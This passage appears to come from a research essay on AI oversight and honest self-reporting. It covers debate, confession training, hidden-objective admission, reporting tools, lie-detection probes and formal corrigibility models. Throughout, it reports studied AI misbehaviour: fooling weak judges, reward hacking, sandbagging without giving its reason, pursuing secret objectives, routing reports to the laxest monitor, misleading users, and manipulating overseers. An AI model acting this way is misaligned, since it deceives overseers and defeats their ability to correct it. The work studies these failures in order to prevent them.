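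The risk of exposure alone doesn't give the planner a reason to disclose flaws in its plan. The planner gets 0 if it reports a flaw, because the overseer stops the plan. If it hides the flaw, it gets 1 when the critic misses it and 0 when the critic finds it, so it never does worse by hiding. Suppose the planner instead loses f for each omission the critic exposes, and the critic finds a hidden flaw with probability d. The planner then does better on average by disclosing if f is greater than (1 − d)/d, which is 0.25 for a critic that finds 80% of hidden flaws and 9 for one that finds 10%.

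Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that experts should not be able to profit when the decision-maker's project fails. A critic that earned more when plans failed would gain by keeping quiet until the damage was done. The critic should earn its reward for proving a flaw before the overseer decides, and nothing for a challenge it can't support.

A successful critic can also weaken its own incentive to search, because it leads the planner to hide fewer flaws. Suppose searching a plan lowers the critic's reward by 0.05, exposing a hidden flaw raises it by 1, and the critic finds 80% of hidden flaws. Searching then raises its expected reward only if more than 6.25% of plans contain a hidden flaw. In case A, 10% of plans are flawed, so once the planner discloses the flaws in more than three eighths of those plans, the critic does better by not searching, and the planner can start hiding flaws again.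 An overseer could keep the critic searching by planting flaws in some plans, much as Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files they gave to agents.

Laboratory experiments with people suggest that competition works less reliably when the informants can lie. In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024), participants guessed whether a hidden number was positive or negative. One or two informants knew the number and sent reports. They could lie, but larger lies cost them more. When there were two, one always wanted the guess to be "positive" and the other "negative". Adding the second informant didn't improve the guesses and roughly doubled the total amount spent on lying.

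Albertazzi and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Sheth in which informants could withhold facts but not misstate them. Competition significantly increased disclosure in that experiment and left recipients better off, although some facts stayed hidden. A critic is therefore more useful when it can point to a log line the overseer can check than when it can only contradict the planner.

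### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question in front of a human judge or a weaker model. The winner gets the reward, so each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes and omissions. If a planner leaves out a flaw, its opponent can win by pointing it out. The proposal relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones.

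Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the earliest tests, in which debaters revealed information about images to help a limited judge classify them.

Later experiments had mixed results, according to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates about a long passage didn't make judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and optimising the debaters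 for persuasiveness improved the results. But Kenton and colleagues found the same year that, without a hidden passage, judges who read a debate didn't consistently beat judges who answered directly.

The test with the hidden passage most closely resembles an overseer's problem, because the debaters hold facts that the judge lacks and each can quote whatever the other has left out.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

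*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with nearly equal gains in both groups. It also made their confidence a better indicator of whether they were right, whereas consultancy tended to make them more confident even when they were wrong.

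Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people, using 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three short turns per debate, and each person judged only one debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. With only two answers to choose from, 57.6% is not far above guessing, and part of the rise came from starting below 50%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

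The table shows what such accuracy would be worth to an overseer who ran exactly the plans the judge called sound. These averages are original calculations, which assume that judges err equally often on sound and flawed plans and would be as accurate on plans as on factual claims. Ignoring the judge would yield 0.5 in case A and 0 in case B.

| Judge and method | Accuracy before → after | Human's average afterwards, A / B |
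|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% → 70.1% | 0.51 / −0.25 |
| People, technical topics, consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 0.23 / −0.78 |
| People, technical topics, debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | 0.35 / −0.56 |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% → 65.3% | 0.45 / −0.37 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% → 90.4% | 0.78 / 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% → 79.0% | 0.63 / −0.03 |

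Acting on the verdict is worthwhile only if the verdict is right at least 69% of the time in case A and 80% in case B. The human judges of COVID-19 claims were right just often enough for case A. In case B, an overseer would do better to keep stopping every plan than to follow any of the human verdicts. Verdicts people gave with high confidence after a debate were more reliable, so an overseer might act on those and stop the other plans.

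The model judges were more accurate from the start, but debate didn't consistently help them. GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant, and Claude Sonnet 4's drop narrowly missed significance. Most other settings showed no gain comparable to the one for people.

Researchers have also begun to use debate as a training method. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of this approach. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, compared with standard training on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that debate training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

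### When a rival doesn't help

A critic can't expose a flaw it hasn't noticed. Suppose the planner in case A reports the 80% of flaws it notices, and the critic also notices 80%. If they miss flaws independently, only 4% get past both, and the human averages 0.884. If the critic is a copy of the planner and misses the same flaws, the average stays at 0.82. Copies of one model are convenient for debate because they are equally capable, but they may share blind spots. Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 finding by Elasky and colleagues that, without hidden information, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

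Both sides may also do better by keeping quiet. If the critic earns 1 point for exposing a flaw but 2 points whenever a project finishes, it gains by letting the flaw pass. Both sides can have a reason to keep quiet even when a debate has a clear winner and loser. Suppose one system argues for plan X and another for plan Y, but both plans would delete the overseer's backups. Mentioning the deletion hurts both cases equally, so neither system gains by it. The overseer could add a third system that argues against both plans.

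Even when somebody names the flaw, the judge has to recognise its importance. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit biases in human judgment, for example by adding jargon or making them longer. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the figure measures the effect of selected manipulations, not the effect of style in an ordinary debate.

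Using several judges may reduce the influence of any one judge's biases. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, weighting human judges' votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy for people, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved on their accuracy before the debate. When panels of similar AI judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

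## Training language models to report their own failures

The system that did the work may have information about shortcuts that a rival system would miss. Some researchers therefore ask a language model for a separate account of what it did, and reward that account only for honesty.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one such method. After the model has answered a user, a further message asks it for a report on the answer. The report, or confession, has three parts:

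- a list of the explicit and implicit instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have satisfied
- an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each of them
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

A separate reward model scores the confession on how complete the list is, how accurate the analysis is and how well it covers the uncertainties. This score is used to train only the confession. The reward for the answer stays the same, even if the model then admits that it cheated.

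Like indifference methods, keeping the rewards separate removes the penalty for reporting bad news, but the confession's reward adds a reason to report it. The separation also keeps the model from learning to make simple mistakes because they are easy to confess.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke it to cheat, scheme, make up facts or break instructions. Averaged over these tests, the model failed to comply and then didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, so the share of failures the model didn't confess must be higher. That share would be 11% if the model failed in 40% of cases, for example, and 44% if it failed in 10%.

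In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the sentences weren't those lengths. Its confession then stated that it had not met the requirement.

In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge, which was bad at counting words, to grade both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to write answers that fooled the judge, and those answers became less accurate. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures.

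### When honesty is the easier way to score

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that the model didn't also learn to fool the judge with its confessions because an honest confession is usually easier to produce than a convincing lie. In their example, a real solution to a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating is the better way to earn the reward for the answer. In the confession, however, the model can show how it cheated, and the judge can check that claim without searching the whole program for faults.

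Let v be the chance that the judge accepts a true confession and t the chance that it accepts a false denial. If both earn the same reward when accepted, confessing earns more on average when v is greater than t, as it is when v = 0.9 and t = 0.5. Suppose, however, that the model has tampered with a measurement in a way the judge would almost never notice, so that t = 0.99. If v is still 0.9 because the judge sometimes fails to follow the model's explanation, denying the tampering earns more. The incentive to confess is therefore weakest for the failures that an overseer is least likely to discover alone.

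Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say that the misbehaviour had caused it to miss an objective. The exception was sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. In many of those cases, the trained model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. Knowing that reason would help an overseer predict what the model will do next more than knowing about the errors would.

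When the model had behaved well, it mostly said so or didn't mention the issue, even before training. False confessions still matter, because an overseer who believes them stops good work. Suppose the overseer stops every plan that comes with a confession and runs the rest. In case A, where 90% of plans are sound, the overseer's average payoff falls by 0.004 for each percentage point of flawed plans that go unconfessed, and by 0.009 for each percentage point of sound plans that come with a false confession. In case B, where half the plans are sound, the figures are 0.02 and 0.005. An overseer of a usually reliable system therefore loses more from a rise in false confessions than from an equal rise in unconfessed flaws.

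The model confesses after it answers, and OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it. If the answer is a plan, the confession can still reach the overseer before the plan is carried out, but if the model has already deleted a database, the confession comes too late to help the overseer stay vigilant.

Barak and colleagues warn that a model might answer honestly about everything the confession form covers and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about. A monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, may find such problems. In many of the team's early comparisons, monitors did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though several of those tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model, not whether it had done something wrong. Confessions still worked when the model wrote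 no chain of thought.

### Teaching a model to admit hidden objectives

When confessions failed in OpenAI's tests, it was mostly because the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. A model that is trying to conceal something is a harder case. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) tested whether a model trained to admit small errors would also admit to a secret goal.

They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In each of the 770 examples, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both the answers and the honest replies, so it learned to give some false answers and then to admit them.

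The test tasks were very different. The model had to do a job for a user while pursuing a second objective that its instructions told it to keep secret. In one task, it organized a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Some tasks lasted 150 turns. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective, while the fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it and falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of the comparison runs. The fine-tuned model's F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of admissions that are true, was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. When the researchers also gave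 the fine-tuned model an innocent cover story, it still revealed as much in three of the four tasks.

Half of these tests involved a hidden objective. If hidden objectives were rarer, the same false alarm rate would make a larger share of admissions false. If one agent in a thousand had a hidden objective, a 1% false alarm rate would produce about ten false admissions for each true one. An admission would then be a reason to investigate the agent, not proof that it had a hidden objective.

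The fine-tuning didn't make the model any less likely to carry out its hidden objective. As a side effect, it made the model less likely to follow a developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's, from 72% of cases to 61%. Since the developer's instructions had also told the model to keep its objective secret, some of the admissions may reflect weaker obedience instead of greater honesty. Li and colleagues think weaker obedience contributed but was probably not the main cause.

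The training carried over to questions about hidden objectives only under certain conditions. When the researchers trained the model only to admit errors that someone else had put in the conversation, not to produce the errors itself, it no longer revealed any details of its hidden objectives. They also tested training on very difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to call its answers false, which was correct but contradicted what it believed, removed most of the honesty about hidden objectives. Training it to report what it believed, even though this was wrong, restored much of that honesty.

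All the hidden objectives came from written instructions. An objective that a model acquires through training may be harder to reveal, because the model might pursue it without being able to describe it.

### Reporting while the work is under way

An overseer could respond sooner if the model sent a warning while it was still working. Golchin and Wetter (2026) report in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* that Lee and colleagues trained agents to report their own scheming by calling a tool. This training reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did.

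Golchin and Wetter tested what models do with such a tool when they haven't been trained to use it. They gave four models one tool for reporting to an AI monitor and another for reporting to a human, along with tools to switch each monitor off. A report had to state the type of misbehaviour, its severity and the evidence. The tasks tempted the models to follow a misleading hint, use a leaked answer or tailor advice to a personal trait such as age. GPT-5 then read each full session and decided which cases the model should have reported.

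| Instruction about the tools | Reports as a share of cases that warranted one |
|---|---|
| Use them when you judge it necessary | 16% |
| Make at least one call | 87% |
| Your evaluation depends on making at least one call | 147% |

A figure above 100% means the models made more reports than there were cases to report. The extra reports were all of minor problems. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models never reported serious misbehaviour, but in one of their examples a model did report a case that the judge considered serious, although the model described it as minor. An overseer who sorted reports by the model's own severity rating would have ranked that report near the bottom.

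The models also preferred the monitor that seemed least strict. When the researchers replaced the single human monitor with a junior, a senior and a lead reviewer, the models divided most of their reports between the AI monitor and the junior reviewer and sent almost none to the lead. They made the same choice for serious problems as for minor ones, where it could be sensible. They justified it by claiming that the AI monitor was more efficient, though nothing in the tool descriptions suggested this.

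These results show why rewarding a model for calling the tool is not enough. The model can earn the reward with a trivial report, just as it can satisfy a demand for confessions by admitting to something harmless. The reward has to depend on whether the report includes the most important failure, and someone has to be able to judge that.

### What happens when nobody rewards the report

A developer can try to avoid this difficulty by first teaching a model to report failures and then training it only on results. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found that the outcome depends largely on chance.

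Researchers started with a small model that already admitted many of its failures. They trained it to combine four numbers in a calculation that reaches a target, rewarding only correct solutions. They repeated the training 20 times, changing only the random choices made during it. The final models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average was 63%, compared with 68% before training, and half the runs ended above the starting level. Rewarding only correct solutions had no consistent effect on how often the models admitted failure.

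Even rounding errors could change how many of its failures a model admitted. When the researchers split the same training batches into pieces of different sizes, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic, the share admitted ranged from 19% to 85%. In another test, they saved one model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times. The resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures.

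The same thing happened to behaviour unrelated to honesty. The researchers taught the model to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to say it, and after further training the phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 90%. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end. This suggests that reports would be more reliable if training specified when the model must make them.

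Feng and colleagues also added a penalty for drifting from the starting model's behaviour on failed attempts. The penalty made admissions much more consistent between runs. Small models solved fewer problems with it, but larger models of about seven billion parameters solved slightly more. Without such a safeguard, a developer can't assume that a new version of a model will report failures as often as the last one, even if it performs equally well on the task.

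### The diamond in the vault

Directly rewarding reports raises the problem that Christiano and colleagues illustrate with their camera-tampering example. In its main version, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It uses a model to predict the camera footage that would follow each plan, and searches for plans where the footage still shows the diamond. The forum post *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* notes that one such plan might put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera. The developers want to train the prediction model to tell them about the screen.

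Overseers train the reporter by asking whether the diamond is safe and rewarding answers that agree with what they see in the footage. A reporter could do well either as a "direct translator", which reports what the system knows, or as a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the footage.

| What happens | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
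| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" | 1 and 1 |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | Empty stand | "Gone" | "Gone" | 1 and 1 |
| A thief takes it and puts up a screen | Diamond | "Gone" | "Safe" | 0 and 1 |

If the training examples include only the first two rows, both reporters earn the same reward, so training could produce either one. If one example in a hundred is an undetected case of the third kind, the honest reporter averages 0.99 and the simulator averages 1. The developers could add examples where they put up the screen themselves and so know the truth, but a simulator that also accounts for what the developers know would still do as well as the honest reporter.

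In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into a theorem, using the same kind of causal diagrams that Carey and Everitt used to define vigilance. They call a variable latent if the developers can't observe it. The training reward can't depend directly on a latent variable, so the diagram has no arrow from that variable to the reward. They prove that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. A method that accepts any sufficiently capable system may instead produce one that imitates the evaluation.

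The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often training would produce a simulator. It also doesn't cover methods that inspect the system's internals.

Confessions have this problem because the judge scores them without ground truth about whether the answer complied. This does no harm when the judge can check an admission, as with the word counts, but otherwise a confession that reports no problems is as hard to verify as the answer itself. Training agents to use a reporting tool has the same weakness if a judge who reads the session sets the reward. Golchin and Wetter's test has it too, because misbehaviour that GPT-5 missed didn't count as a case to report.

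Li and colleagues knew which of their training answers were false, so honest reports never lost reward. But a model that reported what a well-informed grader would say would have fitted the training data equally well. Their tests on hard questions suggest that training can still favour honesty, since the training carried over best when it matched what the model believed. That is encouraging, but a developer can't match reports to a model's beliefs on subjects where those beliefs are unknown.

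The problem mostly does not arise with the bug reports that Bottman and Oblomkov studied, because the model has to supply an input on which the program fails. It does arise when the model claims that a program is correct, because no single input can prove that.

Commenters on a forum copy of the post by Barak and colleagues debated how serious the obstacle is. One argued that language models learn many ways of behaving from human text before anyone rewards them, so honest behavior with a strong head start could survive some mistaken rewards. Another replied that the mistakes all favor imitation, which earns a reward whenever honesty does and sometimes when honesty doesn't. A third pointed out that a model that imitates its graders has to guess how they think. If it guessed wrong in 2% of training examples, and the graders missed tampering in 1%, honesty would earn 0.99 and imitation 0.98.

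I find the third argument most useful because it identifies something developers can change. They can make graders harder to predict and fool. But a more capable model would be better at predicting them, so the advantage may not last.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a related approach. Developers train a model under graders of varying quality and tell it how good each one is. When the model is in use, they ask it to answer as if the grader were ideal. This still relies on the model generalizing correctly to a better grader than any it was trained with.

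### Checking reports against what the model represents

If feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty, developers might compare a model's report with its internal activity. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple formula used to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers a network computes while processing a text.

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to a model's internal activity before reinforcement learning, using logic problems that asked whether a conclusion followed from given facts. They then applied the probe to ten versions of the model that had learned to bluff. Given one problem whose conclusion followed and one whose conclusion didn't, the probe ranked the two correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The models' internal activity still distinguished the two kinds of problem, even though the models had stopped reporting the right answer.

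An overseer who used this probe as an alarm would still have missed most of the bluffs. Training had shifted the scores so far that, with its original cutoff, the probe classified 55% to 98% of the false claims as true. To correct the cutoff, the overseer would need new examples with known answers, which are unavailable when nobody can check the model's work.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors more broadly. Two were probes, one used the probabilities that a model assigned to its answers to follow-up questions, and one was a language model that read the chain of thought. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

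When the researchers instructed models to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. On these models, the scores of the two probes and the probability-based detector fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. The judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but partly because the researchers had chosen models that wrote their hidden beliefs there.

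That choice reflects a difficulty with all such tests. A model trained to say something false may come to believe it, or may just repeat it, and it isn't lying in either case. To show that it is lying, researchers have to establish what it believes, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that the models trained to lie in earlier studies believed the opposite of what they said. They also corrected an error in one well-known probe study, which lowered the share of lies its probe caught from at least 96% to 73%.

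If a system says every plan is sound, and a detector errs equally often on lies and on honest statements, the detector has to meet the same thresholds as the debate verdicts, which are 69% in case A and 80% in case B. A score of 0.82 meets both thresholds, but 0.65 meets neither. Cooney and colleagues conclude that present detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still help as one tool among several.

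Other methods train a model or a separate decoder to put the model's internal states into words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes decoders that translate a network's activations into answers, but it instead trains a second persona within the model, which has direct access to the same internal states. Barak and colleagues see a similar advantage in confessions, because the confessing model can draw on everything it computed while producing the answer.

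Developers can also compare a report with the rest of the model's behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimated what models believed from many of their responses, then asked them for a single probability. It found that for the best models, the stated probability preserved over 90% of the estimate's power to predict their other responses. Weaker models summarized their beliefs much less well. Such consistency shows that a stated probability fits how the model acts, but a human simulator could be consistent too.

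### What developers ask of their models

Developers also state in writing what they expect their models to disclose. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be proactively transparent with the people it works for about its reasoning and about safety-relevant aspects of a situation. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a form of lying. In its work on confessions, OpenAI says it wants its models to "truthfully report on their actions".

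Most experiments on self-reporting test what a model admits when asked, so they don't measure whether models follow these norms. Golchin and Wetter did test whether models would report failures without being asked, but they used DeepSeek and Kimi models and an open OpenAI model, not Claude or OpenAI's flagship models. The file reviews by Smyth and colleagues are more direct evidence. Nobody asked the agents to confess, and current models from both Anthropic and OpenAI misled the user in most of the reviews they left incomplete.

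## Vigilance as a constraint, and the line between informing and manipulating

Even a system trained to report honestly may leave its overseer without enough information to stop it in time. Carey and Everitt's Algorithm 4 makes the overseer's vigilance a requirement. It picks the policy with the highest task reward among those that are obedient and cautious and that ensure vigilance with probability 1. If any policy meets these three constraints, the algorithm returns a shutdown instructable one (Proposition 19), because the constraints are the definition of shutdown instructability. At least one policy usually qualifies. If a system can always shut itself down harmlessly, a policy of always doing so meets the constraints, since no observation ever makes continuing worse than stopping.

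A large enough task reward can outweigh a bonus for vigilance, but not a constraint. But a system that earns 1 for each plan that runs will do no more than the constraint requires. In case A, where 90% of plans are sound, it stays silent, and the human averages 0.5. In case B, where half are sound, it recommends some flawed plans along with the sound ones, as in the Bayesian persuasion example, and the human averages 0. Under a constraint based on the fully informed request, the human would average 0.9 in case A and 0.5 in case B.

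### The circularity of a value-laden constraint

Algorithm 4 is hard to use because vigilance and caution depend on U, the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt point out that a designer who had U could build a system to maximise it, which would make instructions much less useful. A corrigible system is also meant to protect people from mistakes in its utility function, but a mistake in specifying U would carry over into the constraint.

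Suppose the designer of a system for case B thinks the human loses 1 from a flawed plan, when the actual loss is 4. Running every plan then appears to be worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, the same as shutdown. If the system calls every plan sound and the overseer believes it, the system satisfies the constraint as written, but the human loses an average of 1.5 per plan.

Obedience doesn't depend on anyone's values, but the system still needs a correct concept of shutdown. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and it would achieve little if the system had handed its work to other agents.

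Carey and Everitt reply that designers may be able to approximate vigilance and caution without knowing U. For vigilance, they suggest having AI advisers debate a plan, training systems to describe consequences, and using tools that detect lies. For caution, they suggest methods that favour small or reversible effects.

A designer also needs to know less about U to check vigilance than to maximise U. The designer only has to know whether continuing is worse than stopping, and the check allows unnecessary stops, so the designer can plan for the worst case. If a sound plan is worth 1 and a flawed one is worth -L, continuing breaks even when the plan has an L / (1 + L) chance of being sound. A designer who knows only that L is between 2 and 9 can use 90%, the threshold for L = 9. In case B, the system could then recommend one flawed plan for every nine sound ones, and a human whose true loss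 is 4 would average 0.28. But the overseer would also stop plans with an 85% chance of being sound, which are worth 0.25 to this human.

### What lapses of vigilance cost

Suppose the system is obedient and cautious, but the overseer's vigilance lapses with probability d, and each lapse leaves the human worse off than shutdown by at most M on average. The proof of Proposition 6 still works except where the overseer lapses, and the lapses lower the human's expected utility by at most dM, so E[U] ≥ E[U₀] − dM. Caution guarantees that E[U₀] is at least 0, so the human's expected utility can fall no lower than −dM. When d = 0, this result reduces to Proposition 6.

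The bound shows how rare lapses must be. In case B, a system that reports every flaw gives a vigilant overseer an average gain of 0.5. The table shows the lapse rate, as a share of all plans, that would cancel this gain. The last column shows how many independent trials a designer would need to run without a lapse to be 95% confident that the true lapse rate is below that rate.

| Cost of a lapse, M | Lapse rate that cancels the gain | Trials needed without a lapse |
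|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 23 |
| 100 | 0.5% | about 600 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | about 60,000 |

Carey and Everitt's Lemma 22, which formalizes the penalty argument behind Theorem 14, seems to rule out any such tolerance. If a policy leaves the overseer vigilant with probability less than 1, some utility function makes the human's expected utility arbitrarily low without changing when the overseer lapses.

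The two results are compatible because the bound of −dM treats the human's wishes, and therefore M, as fixed, while the lemma lets the wishes vary without limit. A designer who wants to tolerate some lapses therefore has to argue that M is limited for any wishes the overseer might reasonably have. Restricting what the system can do makes that argument easier. For example, a system that can't touch the backups can't cause the loss from a wrongly approved deletion, however inattentive the overseer is.

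### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, objects that Carey and Everitt's approach assumes access to the human's utility, and proposes five separate objectives instead. From the highest weight to the lowest, they are:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
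3. Truthfulness: +1 if every sentence the system sends is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how far a range of other goals remains achievable.
5. Task utility: a value between −B and B.

The system maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that a gain on a lower objective can't make up for a violation of a higher one. The payoffs in cases A and B give B = 4. If the impact penalty is always either 0 or 1, the weights 19, 11, 10, 9 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. A lie then loses 20 on truthfulness and gains at most 9 on impact and 8 on the task, so lying never increases the total.

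Theorem 1 states that, in a version of the partially observable off-switch game where the system can send messages, the best policy always waits, keeps the switch working, never sends a false message and minimises its impact, and only then pursues the task. This policy waits even in games where Garber and colleagues found that a system sharing the human's goal would do better by acting alone.

Theorem 2 allows for mistakes in learning and planning. Let ε be the planning error plus four times the error in the learned objective. The probability that the system acts alone, switches itself off, lies or has too large an impact is then at most Cε, where C depends on the gaps between the weights. For the weights above, C is 7/3. If ε is 0.01, the system does any of these things at most 2.3% of the time, and the human's expected utility is at least −4 × 0.023, or about −0.09.

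This bound has the same form as −dM, but it covers only the system's failures. Nayebi assumes a vigilant overseer both here and in Proposition 3, which shows that the human benefits on average when the system follows the ranked objectives exactly. Any lapses by the overseer would add to the loss.

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility alone doesn't guarantee a benefit, using an example where running is worth −2, stopping is worth −1 and the overseer approves everything. The system in this example isn't cautious, but case B showed that an overseer who approves everything can lose with a cautious system too.

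Theorem 3 extends the results to long jobs, but its guarantee of benefit to the human is nearly empty. Nayebi notes that the guarantee is meaningful if even the worst round without a safety failure is worth at least B. Since no round can be worth more than B, every safe round would have to be worth exactly B, and the formula then allows no error. The theorem's limit on safety failures doesn't have this problem, but it requires large gaps between the weights. With impact penalties of 0 or 1, a designer can make the gaps large enough only if the system values each round less than a third as much as the one before. Otherwise, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards.

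### Truthful messages that leave things out

Nayebi's truthfulness term penalises falsehood but does not reward completeness. A system that sends no message has sent no false sentence, so it scores +1, the same as one that reports everything. The proof of Theorem 1 allows the system to replace a lie with an empty message, and Nayebi acknowledges there that a truthful message can omit crucial information.

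In a 2026 workshop version of the paper, Nayebi argues that the low-impact term prevents truthful but misleading statements from leading to irreversible outcomes. That depends on which goals the term includes. The paper's examples are whether someone could still switch the system off and whether the system's own objectives are unchanged. A plan that loses the human 4 without affecting either one is not penalized, so the term gives the system no reason to mention the flaw.

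The workshop version also describes the term as penalising any change the system causes in the chance that someone presses the off switch. Taken literally, this would penalise an honest warning, because a warning makes the overseer more likely to press the switch. The formula measures only whether someone could press it, which avoids this problem but leaves the system indifferent between warning the overseer and staying silent.

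The choice among truthful, low-impact messages then depends on the task objective. If the task utility is the human's utility, the system gains by informing the overseer, as in an assistance game, but if it earns 1 whenever a plan runs, it does best in case A by staying silent. Nayebi's results about human benefit treat the task utility as the human's, but the 2025 paper suggests using an ordinary reward learned from feedback in practice. Such rewards can favour systems that hide their errors.

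Nayebi can define truthfulness without the human's utility function because the truth of a sentence depends only on the facts and the definition doesn't cover omissions. Adding a term for completeness would bring back the circularity, since whether an omission matters depends on what the overseer wants.

*Truth and Deception* (2026) separates penalties for lying from penalties for deception, using a formal model in which a sender has to describe a situation in words that don't capture everything relevant. A literally false message need not deceive anyone. If a system always overstates a plan's chance of success by ten percentage points and the overseer knows this, the overseer can subtract ten. But a literally true message can deceive an overseer who corrects for a bias that isn't there. In the model, a larger penalty for lying reduces bias but makes messages less precise, whereas a larger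 penalty for deception makes messages more informative but also more biased in ways the receiver can predict.

### Manipulating an overseer into vigilance

Informing and manipulating can both work through the overseer's belief, so a designer may not be able to permit one and forbid the other by allowing some causal paths and blocking others. This is also why indifference methods remove the system's incentive to inform along with its incentive to deceive.

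Requiring vigilance doesn't separate informing from manipulating either. Carey and Everitt concede that a shutdown instructable system might manipulate a human into being vigilant, as long as it does enough good to offset the harm of the manipulation. It could also influence the human's mood, preferences or instructions about things other than shutdown. In their example, a system cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

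Requiring certainty can even favour manipulation. Suppose an overseer misses one plain warning in a hundred but never misses an alarming one. The alarming warnings also make the overseer nervous enough to stop a tenth of the sound plans. The human averages 0.48 with plain warnings and 0.45 with alarming ones in case B, and 0.896 and 0.81 in case A. Plain warnings are better for the human in both cases, but if these are the only two options, Algorithm 4 has to choose the alarming ones because only they ensure vigilance with probability 1.

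*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates the question of whether something is manipulation from the question of whether it is wrong. It identifies manipulation by features such as how hidden the influence is, whether it exploits a weakness and whether it targets a particular person. Whether the manipulation is wrong depends partly on whether the influence benefits the user. Under this approach, frightening an overseer into vigilance could be manipulation even if it prevented a disaster.

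### Two difficult reports

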